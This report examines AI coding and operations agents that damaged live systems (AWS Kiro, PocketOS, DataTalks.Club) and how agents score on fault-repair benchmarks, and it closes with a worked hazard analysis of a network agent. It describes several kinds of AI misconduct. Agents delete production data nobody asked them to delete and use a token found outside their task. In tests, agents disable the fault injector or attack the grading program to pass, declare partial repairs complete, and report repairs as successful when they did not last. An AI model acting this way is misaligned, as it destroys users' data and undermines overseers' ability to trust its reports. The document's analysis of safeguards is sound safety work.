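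Both denials came before investigators had established the causes, but Microsoft and Bedford's later explanations do not involve an agent either. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* quotes two analysts at the research firm Forrester, who call the November outages "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems".

AI agents have damaged other live systems, though on a much smaller scale. Engineers call a system that serves real customers "production" and usually keep a separate copy, called staging, for tests.

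### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026). This interrupted a service for 13 hours. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and the interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

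An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters. In a public rebuttal, Amazon then blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, meaning a set of permissions, was badly configured, and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same trouble. The company had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the event brief but did not give a duration or say what Kiro did, and it has not publicly denied the deletion.

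The two explanations are compatible, because Kiro chose to delete the environment and its role allowed it to. Either a narrower role or a decision to repair the environment without deleting it would have prevented the outage.

An approval step could also have stopped the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Neither side has said whether the engineer had turned this off or had agreed to the deletion, though a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Such a change would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The public accounts do not show whether anyone had confused a test system with production, or whether missing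 backups prolonged the outage.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. According to The Decoder, this is in tension with the claim of user error. Both can be true, because a reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. But the new requirement suggests that the company's rules had a gap, which the "user error" explanation omits.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But how often this happens depends on how often people and agents choose to delete things. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for work done with or without them.

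The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the Q Developer incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the Q Developer incident affected only internal work.

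Another dispute, in March 2026, concerned outages at Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica (2026) reports, under the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI had disappeared from the note before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool did not need permission to change anything, because the engineer acted on its advice. Human approval gives little protection if the approver relies on the same bad advice.

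### What the PocketOS agent was asked to do

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

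The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token, a secret string that authorizes a program to act for a Railway account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, and Railway deleted the volume containing the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

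Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway's tokens were not limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project and environment, but admitted that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

Both are partly right. A token limited to staging should have kept the agent out of production. But Abdelwahab describes no token customers can create for their own scripts that permits changes to domains and forbids deletions. A narrower token for the domains of Crane's production site might still have been able to delete the production database.

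Railway's environments are meant to prevent an action in staging from affecting production. The delete request, which both men reproduce, identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not specify an environment, so Railway's software could not detect that the agent expected to be working in staging. If Railway had also required the request to name the environment, the software could have rejected a mismatch, much as Amazon's DNS service does when a lock record has changed.

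Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. In Leveson's terms, its process model was wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about what a chatbot reports about itself. A language model composes such an answer when it is asked, so the answer is not a record of how it made the choice. Railway's account does confirm the request, the token and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

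The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted concerned git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A filter that enforced the rule literally would have let the request through, although most people would assume that a ban on lesser damage also covered something worse. The rule was only text given to the model, and Crane's main complaint is that nothing in the token or the API enforced it. He adds that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had published a statement comparable to Railway's when the data came back.

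### Why the backups disappeared too

According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. He quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups help if a bad update corrupts the database, but not if someone deletes the volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

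Abdelwahab describes the loss differently, saying that the API request also deleted the backups' records, which made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. It recovered all of PocketOS's data, though he does not say from which copy. On either account, the backups PocketOS could use without Railway's help depended on the volume they were supposed to replace. The offsite copies were more independent, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

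A deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been easier to reverse, because the dashboard waited 48 hours before removing a volume, while the API removed it at once. On 1 May 2026, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* that it had extended the delay to the API so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data with one request. It now also delays the deletion of backups.

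DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering, lost its database and automated backups together on 26 February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent involved was Anthropic's Claude Code, which was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, had wanted a second website to share the same infrastructure because separate setups would cost more. Claude had advised against sharing it, according to Tom's Hardware.

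Terraform has separate steps for planning and applying changes so that a person can review the plan first. Grigorev wrote that he had let Claude Code run both steps instead of checking the plan himself (quoted in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a discussion started by dsr12, 2026). Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions that ended with the agent running Terraform's "destroy" command. The deletion put 2.5 years of data at risk until AWS restored a backup.

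"User error" fits this case better than the other two, because Grigorev had rejected a warning and stopped reviewing. The shared infrastructure also mattered, because it meant that work on one website could destroy the other.

### Could a person or a script have done it?

A Railway customer made a similar mistake eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how two volumes attached to one database service in the same place stopped the database from starting. The customer deleted one with the same API request used in the PocketOS deletion, but that volume held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention offsite copies. The customer wrote "I deleted" and did not mention an agent.

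The API was therefore dangerous for people too, and Railway had received at least one warning. But antjanlaban had a reason to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while the PocketOS agent was working on a task that did not call for a deletion and used a credential nobody had given it for that task. A person with access to the same files could have done what the agent did, but antjanlaban's mistake is not evidence that people often do.

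A simple script can also cause great damage, as Cloudflare's clean-up task did in February 2026. But a script's commands are written before it runs, so a reviewer can check them for deletions. A script written for the staging task at PocketOS would probably have stopped with an error when the credentials did not match. It would have deleted a volume only if its author had included that step. The agent responded to the error by trying something else, and it could run any command that any token on the machine allowed.

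Excess permission is a latent defect that an agent is more likely than a person to trigger. Crane's token could always delete volumes, but this did no harm while people used it only for domain names. Limiting the token given to an agent is not enough if the agent can read another token on the same disk.

An agent can also write a new script in the middle of a task. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code could not refresh a copy of a project with the existing script, so it wrote its own clean-up script. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the new script did not fully protect linked folders and deleted 48,218 of the developer's working files in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, which makes the details hard to check. If they are correct, reviewing the existing script would not have revealed the danger.

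### What speed changes

Railway's API deleted a volume immediately whether a person or an agent sent the request, so speed mattered less at PocketOS than the nine seconds suggest. An agent mainly shortens the time before the request, when a person might have hesitated or asked a colleague.

Agents can also take many more actions than people. Suppose one action in 100,000 destroys something important, whoever takes it. An engineer who takes 20 actions a day would do this once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. A group of agents taking 2,000 actions a day would do it once every 50 days. So if Amazon counts mistakes per action, it could be right that AI tools make no more mistakes than people, even if its employees see more outages.

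Abdelwahab also thinks that agents respond worse than people to their own mistakes. He writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. He gives no measurements, and the developer's story on Reddit is a counterexample, since Claude Code reported the damage and told its user to stop and read the message. More basically, he argues that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user wanted.

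Railway's remedy is to steer agents towards a separate interface with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Users choose which projects an agent may reach. The fixed set rules out actions that Railway has not provided for, but an agent with permission to change two projects could still make a permitted change to the wrong one. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

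## How well AI agents diagnose and repair faults

Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies offer agents that diagnose and repair faults in live systems, unlike the agents that deleted data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which were doing other work. Researchers test repair agents by deliberately breaking copies of online services. In 2026 the best agents repaired more than half of the faults in tests that introduced only a few at a time, but when dozens of faults overlapped, they repaired hardly any in time. In one test, no agent fully explained a failure that two conditions had caused together.

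### How a test works

A live test starts with a working copy of a service, usually a demonstration shop or social network made up of ten to fifty small programs. Kubernetes, a widely used control system, keeps the programs running, and a traffic generator sends them requests as customers would. The researchers then inject a fault, for example by giving one program the wrong network port. The agent gets tools for reading logs and measurements and for changing settings. When the agent says it has finished, the test checks whether the service works again.

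*AIOpsLab* (2025) introduced an early framework of this kind, developed at Microsoft. *RIVA* (2026) describes its four tasks as detecting that something is wrong, locating the responsible component, explaining the cause, and repairing the fault. An agent can succeed at one task and fail at the next. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) gives the example of a DNS fault between a shopping-cart program and a service it needs. An agent that restarts the cart program has found the right place, but the faulty DNS rule remains after the restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents tested chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

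Another early test, *ITBench*, began in 2025 with 102 scenarios in reliability, security and financial operations. Fu and colleagues later counted 42 reliability scenarios in it, while AIOpsLab has 48 problems. A third test, OpenRCA, has 335 problems but uses only recorded data, so the agent cannot run a new check or try a repair. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a recorded version of ITBench in May 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score for naming the cause, at 47%.

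An agent can score well on the older live tests without repairing the fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that in AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. A loop that kept restarting programs could also pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting cleared the alert even though the defect remained. Newer tests have had similar flaws. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading program instead of completing the task.

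### Single faults, several faults and interactions

SREGym has 90 problems and can add noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The table gives its results without noise. "Both" means a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in the same run.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both | Both, 34 older problems | Both, 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
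| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

The older problems come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and most involve one fault in an application. The new ones include hardware faults and self-sustaining overloads. The drop is large, but each agent made only 39 attempts at the new problems. Claude Code did better on them with noise (19 successes) than without it (11), probably by chance.

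The new group also mixes component faults with interactions. A failing disk is a fault in one component, yet no agent identified the disk as the cause in any of nine runs. The clearest interaction is a retry storm in a hotel-booking service, whose programs wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's responses and retry a request up to 30 times. The service handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief shortage of processor time makes every response late. With the first attempt and 30 retries for each request, the load can then reach 93,000 attempts for each second's requests (3,000 × 31), and the overload continues after the shortage ends.

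In problems of this kind, the agents usually found the bad setting, which was visible in the records of individual requests. They almost never found the limit on processor time or memory that made the setting dangerous, because the limit produced no error message. One Codex run found the limit but then dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the setting and the limit interacted. Some still restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the programs.

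In a larger comparison of a different kind, Fu and colleagues found that agents passed 47.8% of trials with one planted cause and 31.4% of trials with two or three, across 20 tasks. They warn against reading this difference as causal because the two groups use different applications. Thirteen of the tasks share one application, a chat service modelled on Slack. The average pass rate was 49.7% on the seven of these with a single cause and 24.7% on the other six. But an agent that passes half of all single-cause tasks would pass two independent ones together about a quarter of the time (0.497² ≈ 0.247), so this gap is not evidence that faults are harder to repair in combination than separately.

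The number of planted faults is also a poor indicator of whether components interact. The hardest Incident-Arena task had a single fault, in the program that puts messages in order, and agents passed it in 2 of 150 trials. Agents can also fail on faults inside one component. *DiagDBench* (2026) tested eight agents on database problems, and their scores for the PostgreSQL database ranged from 20 to 57. In DBA-Bench, another database test that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

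### A repair for a rule that did not exist

Clark and colleagues describe a run in which the agent gave a wrong explanation that exactly fitted its main measurement. The fault was in GOGC, a setting that controls how often programs written in Go clear unused memory. The researchers had set it to make every program clear memory far too often, and had limited the computing capacity available for the extra work.

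The agent looked at the traces, which record how long each step of a request takes, and found a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the program that receives customers' requests and the service that looks up profiles. The profile service finished its own work in microseconds, so the agent concluded that the network was causing the delay. It then reported that a rule on the profile service's network connection was holding up traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, although one would have accounted for the whole gap.

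The agent never inspected GOGC. It proposed repairs to the imaginary rule and did not restart the programs, although clearing the overload required restarting them. Listing the rules on that connection would have exposed the mistake. Comparing the profile service with its neighbours probably would have too, since the bad setting affected every program. In Leveson's terms, the agent had built its process model from feedback about one path through the system.

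All the agents in SREGym tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and interpret later evidence as support for it. In one problem, the researchers set a wrong password on a database. The agents saw that the network connection succeeded but the login failed, which points to the password, yet they often blamed a low memory limit they had noticed earlier.

### Correct repairs that still failed

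Fu and colleagues count a repair as successful only if it lasts. After the agent finishes, they keep sending traffic for three minutes, and restart the affected program or repeat the trigger. They also fail any agent that changed something outside the task. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its trials across all reasoning settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. The paper reports Astra's result at its best setting as 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places.

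Agents usually found a correct action, at a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour they had. In 55% of runs they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to make changes. In 145 runs the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it raised a connection limit too far after setting it correctly.

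On tasks with several faults, agents also carried out only part of the solution in 595 runs, and declared the work complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 runs passed.

Checking a repair once is not enough either. In a separate experiment, an outside program restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time because its test happened to run just before the fault returned.

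### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about sixty faults in an hour, with about six active at once. The agent is started every two minutes and is not told when a fault begins. For each fault, it gets a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for naming the cause, and a third for repairing the fault. The best of ten methods, which sorts alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once each time it starts, scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed set of instructions with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the test removed them.

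Two runs with the same type of fault, a bad software version, show how agents lost time. In one, the agent identified the affected service and restored the earlier version three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code also identified the right service, but first tried two settings changes that had no effect and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked. It restored the earlier version two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

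Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had acted. With the model Kimi K2.5, one method produced 50% more failed or slow traffic than a run without repairs, while the same method with GPT-5.6 Luna produced 6.5% less. Each figure averages only three runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

The test is deliberately hard, and neither model is among the strongest available. Faults end by themselves after 4 to 12 minutes, while Amazon's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the DynamoDB failure, so a human team might also repair very little. Agents did better with fewer faults. A simple agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none on the full schedule, though other conditions also differed between these runs.

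### Undoing a failed repair

An agent can retry a repair with less risk if it can reverse a failed attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose STRATUS, a system with separate agents for detection, diagnosis and repair, and a fixed procedure that controls when each one acts. After each attempted repair, STRATUS checks whether the alerts have cleared, the system is healthy and requests succeed. If the attempt has left the system worse, an undo agent reverses it, and the next attempt starts from the earlier state.

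STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest repair rate in SREGym, which shares several authors with STRATUS. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo and retry. STRATUS made an average of 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when the diagnosis was right. It still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, compared with 54.1% for Claude Code with the same model.

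This advantage disappeared when the researchers added noise. STRATUS's overall repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. STRATUS may have done worse because an unrelated disturbance makes it harder to tell whether a repair has helped. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of undoing.

Undoing also has limits that no agent can remove, because reversing an action does not always reverse its effects.

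| Action | How to reverse it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Restore the old value | Failed requests, a backlog, wrong or duplicate records |
| Move traffic elsewhere | Move it back | Servers that the extra load disabled |
| Restart a program | Not possible | Loss of data held in memory and of evidence about the fault |
| Delete stored data | Restore an independent copy | Loss of everything since that copy |
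| Send a message or charge a card | Not possible, only correct or refund it | Whatever the recipient has already done |

In SREGym, deletions made up 5% to 11% of the commands agents used to change the system. Many deletions in Kubernetes are harmless because Kubernetes automatically replaces a deleted program, but a delete command can also permanently remove a database. An undo agent therefore needs to know in advance whether an action is reversible, because some actions, such as the deletion of PocketOS's volume, are not.

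Restoring an old value is also risky if someone else has changed the setting in the meantime. An undo step that didn't check for this would overwrite the newer value, as Amazon's slow enactor did. The undo mechanism can also hinder recovery, as Amazon's rollback record did.

### Speed and the cost of delay

The main argument for agents is that people are too slow. Chen and colleagues note that a single large computing cluster can have hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures, and argue that human engineers can hardly keep up. Microsoft's engineers took three hours just to rule out a surge in traffic. Codex averaged just over six minutes per SREGym problem, counting each unfinished run as 30 minutes, the time limit.

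Taking more steps or reasoning more does not always produce a better answer. In Artificial Analysis' test, which penalises agents for naming components that were not responsible, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored about 46%. In Incident-Arena, the highest reasoning setting cost more than twice as much as the lowest and raised the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance.

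A rough calculation shows when an agent's speed justifies the risk. Suppose engineers need 50 minutes to repair a fault. An agent tries first, takes 5 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the engineers take over. The average outage falls to 25 minutes (5 + 0.4 × 50). Now suppose that 5% of the agent's attempts also cause new damage. The agent still shortens outages on average if that damage takes less than 500 minutes to repair, or a little over eight hours. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours for its data. If repairs took that long, the average outage would be much longer with the agent than without it. The success rates in the tests are therefore less informative than how often the worst mistakes happen and how much damage they do, which are hard to estimate from small samples.

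### Evidence from live systems

These scores all come from test systems. Vendors' own figures can be much higher because their tests are easier. Rootly, which is building an agent for this work, reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on the company's own test, which Clark and colleagues describe as a fixed set of questions and answers. In SREGym, Claude Code with the same model diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of problems. The makers of two commercial agents, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout, used SREGym when they released their products, but it doesn't measure how the agents perform in customers' systems. Amazon's engineers used the company's assistant on a real failure, the DynamoDB outage, but only to analyse it afterwards.

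*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, cites repairs within fixed limits as an example of measuring outcomes in production. To help a buyer, such a measurement would have to count how often an agent's change restored a real service and how often engineers had to reverse it. The survey concludes that an agent should be given a level of authority only after an evaluation at that level shows recovery with acceptable side effects. By this standard, a good record of diagnosis is not enough to let an agent make changes.

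### What a small copy leaves out

Incident-Arena runs each service on one rented machine with eight virtual processors and monitors the service for three minutes after a repair. A check that short could miss a defect like the one in Microsoft's fix, which ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused an outage.

A system's size also affects which repairs are safe. Restarting every program takes little effort on a small copy, and in SREGym it helped to clear self-sustaining overloads. At Microsoft, waiting traffic often overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned to service. An agent that has learned from tests to restart everything could therefore prolong the same kind of failure in a large system.

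In tests, the agent's own tools usually keep working. Incident-Arena plants its faults in the application, runs the monitoring in separate programs, and protects the connection to the language model's provider. In the Facebook and Rogers outages, however, engineers lost many of their tools along with the network. An agent that reaches its model over the failed network would stop working too.

A test also rarely includes other controllers. In practice, engineers, automatic systems and other copies of the agent may be changing the same settings. Copies of one agent would be poor backups for each other because they will often fail on the same faults. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the Incident-Arena tasks in all 15 trials and four others in none. If its 59% pass rate had applied equally to every task, it would have passed a given task three times in a row about 21% of the time (0.59³), but the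 actual figure was 41%. A different model may not fail on the same faults, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of its trials on one of the four tasks that Astra always failed.

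## Designing safe control: a worked hazard analysis of a network agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson derived from her accident model, can identify which commands an agent's owner should block before the agent goes into service. A test score can't do this, because it only shows how often the agent repairs a fault. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: decide which losses to prevent, draw the control loops, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. The agent analysed below and all its figures are imaginary.

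### The agent, the losses and the hazards

A company's data centre has two edge routers, A and B, each connected to a different outside carrier. Both are meant to announce routes for the same 40 blocks of addresses. Each router can carry 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). Traffic peaks at 120 Gbit/s by day and falls to 60 at night, so one router can carry all the traffic only at night.

Before a crew works on a router, an AI agent drains it by withdrawing its routes, ten a minute for four minutes. When the crew has finished, the agent restores the routes. The agent reads maintenance tickets and network measurements and decides when to send each command.

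The company wants to prevent two losses: users cannot reach its services (L1), and engineers can no longer manage the network (L2). Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components or causes at this stage, because a loss described as "router failure" would direct attention to the routers too early.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The company cannot stop a digger from cutting B's fibre, but it can avoid depending on B alone for longer than necessary.

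| Hazard | State of the system | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Some addresses have no working route | L1, L2 |
| H2 | The working routes cannot carry all the traffic | L1, L2 |
| H3 | A router that a crew is about to disconnect still carries traffic | L1 |
| H4 | Only one router has routes, although no maintenance requires it | L1, L2 |

H4 needs its last clause because the network has to depend on one router during maintenance, and a hazard should be a state the owner can rule out.

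In the control loop, the agent is the controller, the flow of traffic through A and B is the process, and the actions are withdrawing and restoring routes. Feedback comes from each router's list of announced routes, from traffic counters, and from probes, which are small test messages sent from outside networks. The process model covers which routers are functioning, how much traffic each carries, and who is working on them.

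On-call engineers and other copies of the agent can change the same routes. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control loops sometimes immediately exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands with no way to detect the conflict. This design has that flaw because nothing connects the agent to the engineers or to its copies.

### Four unsafe actions

Withdrawing A's routes can be harmless or disastrous depending on the state of the network, so the description of each unsafe action must include the network's actual state. The agent's estimate of that state comes later in the analysis, as a possible cause of the unsafe action.

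| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not restore A's routes after the crew has finished and A works again | H4, then H2 |
| Provided | The agent withdraws A's routes while B is out of service | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent withdraws A's routes after B has returned to service but before B carries traffic | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops draining A after 20 of its 40 routes when a crew is due to disconnect it | H3 |

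Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". A controller either omits an action that the system needs or takes one that is wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But each type can cover many contexts. Withdrawing A's routes during the day is another unsafe action of the second type, because B would have to carry 120 Gbit/s.

Users would not notice the first unsafe action in the table until morning, when traffic passed 100 Gbit/s. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that a system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before a loss occurs. Engineers could restore A at any time during the night, but only if they learned that its routes were missing.

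### Tracing the causes

Analysts next look for faults in each part of the control loop: the controller, the feedback, the path that commands take and the controlled process.

The agent could withdraw the last working route because its process model is out of date. For example, it finds at 1:00 a.m. that B is working, then spends 11 minutes reading the ticket and preparing its commands. B fails at 1:08, and at 1:11 the agent starts to withdraw A's routes. The 1:00 result is still in the text that the language model works from, and nothing marks it as old. Amazon's slow enactor also relied on an outdated comparison.

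A second controller can cause the same loss even when every reading is fresh. Suppose one copy of the agent receives a ticket for router A and another receives a ticket for router B. Each copy checks that the other router is working, then begins to drain its own. Four minutes later, neither router has any routes, although either drain would have been safe alone.

The agent might withdraw A's routes too early because its feedback shows which routes the router has announced, not whether other networks have received them. After work on B, the router's list shows 40 announced routes, and the agent concludes that B is carrying traffic. But B's carrier still has to accept the routes and pass them on to other networks. This takes time, and an error in the carrier's filters could prevent it altogether.

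A drain could stop halfway if the agent's connection depends on a route that it withdraws. In this example, the agent runs in a rented cloud and reaches the routers through an address in the twentieth block. Only A announces that block, because of an old mistake in B's configuration. When the agent withdraws that route, it disconnects itself, as Facebook disconnected its engineers in 2021. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four conditions for control: a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe it. The agent can no longer act on the system or observe it, so it cannot finish the drain, reverse it or warn the crew.

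The agent could fail to restore A's routes because it assumes that its last command worked, a flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe as common in controllers. It sends the restore command while A is still restarting, A doesn't execute it, and the agent closes the ticket.

Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to examine the rules by which a controller chooses its actions. Engineers can read those rules in an ordinary program but not in a language model. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that the agent may send any command it has permission to send, in any context. This means the company has to enforce the most important constraints outside the agent.

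### Constraints that engineers can test

Turning each unsafe action around gives a constraint. Adding a measurement and a time limit makes the constraint testable.

| Unsafe action | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Route not restored | Within 10 minutes of the end of the work, A must carry traffic or an engineer must receive an alarm | Make A ignore the restore command |
| Last route withdrawn | A withdrawal may take effect only if another working router can carry all the traffic with 20% of its capacity free | Disable B after the agent's check, then separately request both drains at once |
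| Withdrawn too early | Probes from outside must have reached the data centre through B for 5 minutes before A's routes are withdrawn | Let B announce its routes but discard the packets |
| Drain stopped halfway | A drain must finish or reverse within 10 minutes, and the crew may disconnect A only when it carries no traffic | Cut the agent's connection after the twentieth route |

For all four tests, the team has to run the agent with routers, probes, a second copy of the agent and a simulated crew, and introduce the disturbance at the right moment. Asking the agent whether it would ever withdraw the last working route would establish very little.

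The limits of 10 minutes and 20% are engineering choices, since STPA does not supply such values. Leveson and Thomas leave them "TBD" (to be determined) in their own example of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

### Safeguards and their limits

The second constraint calls for a check at the moment of action. A small program, here called the gate, could stand between the agent and the routers and hold the only credentials for changing routes. It would handle one request at a time, measure B's state itself, then send or refuse the command. Once it had accepted a drain of A, it would refuse to withdraw anything from B until A was back. This would resolve the conflict between the two copies of the agent, but engineers would have to send their manual changes through the gate too.

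The gate gives little protection against random breakdowns. If B fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during the agent's 11 minutes of preparation is about 0.02%, and the gate removes nearly all of that risk. But the crew then works on A for four hours, during which B has a 0.4% chance of failing. The gate is more useful against overlapping jobs, since crews do most of their work on the same quiet nights. For a failure of B during the work, the company needs a different kind of constraint, on what must happen once a hazard exists. For example, it might require that the crew be able to return A to service within 15 minutes.

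The gate should also cap the rate and extent of changes. It could allow only one drained router per site and ten withdrawals a minute. But a cap treats all routes alike, and in this network losing the twentieth block alone is enough to disconnect the agent. A cap as low as one route a minute would make a drain take 40 minutes, breaking the 10-minute limit and leaving more time for something to interrupt it. If the company runs several agents, a cap on each one does not limit their combined changes.

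A staged rollout starts a new version of the agent at one small site, which limits the damage if it behaves badly. But a good record there, like the FAA's 68 successful installations, is weak evidence against a rare failure. The small site may also never have two jobs on the same night, and then the conflict between copies cannot appear there. Leveson warns in *Safety-III* that when a system has no losses, people often conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

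Independent recovery access would let engineers restore routes when both A and B are unreachable. It could combine a connection through a third carrier with a confirmation timer in each router, the safeguard that Rogers had not switched on. The timer would reverse a drain that had cut off the agent. The crew must wait for the agent to confirm the drain before opening a router, or the timer might restore routes to it after they have opened it. The separate connection may also have hidden dependencies, such as a login server inside the data centre, and only a drill with both routers disconnected will reliably reveal them. The connection also gives attackers another way in, which STPA covers by having analysts ask how an adversary could cause each scenario.

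Owners tend to choose human approval as their first safeguard, but an incident at Google shows how it can fail. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe how, in 2021, incorrect figures led a program that sets computing quotas to schedule far too large a reduction for an important service. Google delayed such reductions for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice of this one, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

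A notice that repeated the same wrong figures would not have been enough. For the same reason, an engineer who approves a drain should see the gate's own measurements as well as the agent's summary. The number of requests matters too. Suppose the company has many sites, its agents request 40 drains a night, and one request in 1,000 is unsafe. On average, the approver then sees one unsafe request every 25 nights, among 999 that deserve approval.

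### Bainbridge on people who rarely operate a system

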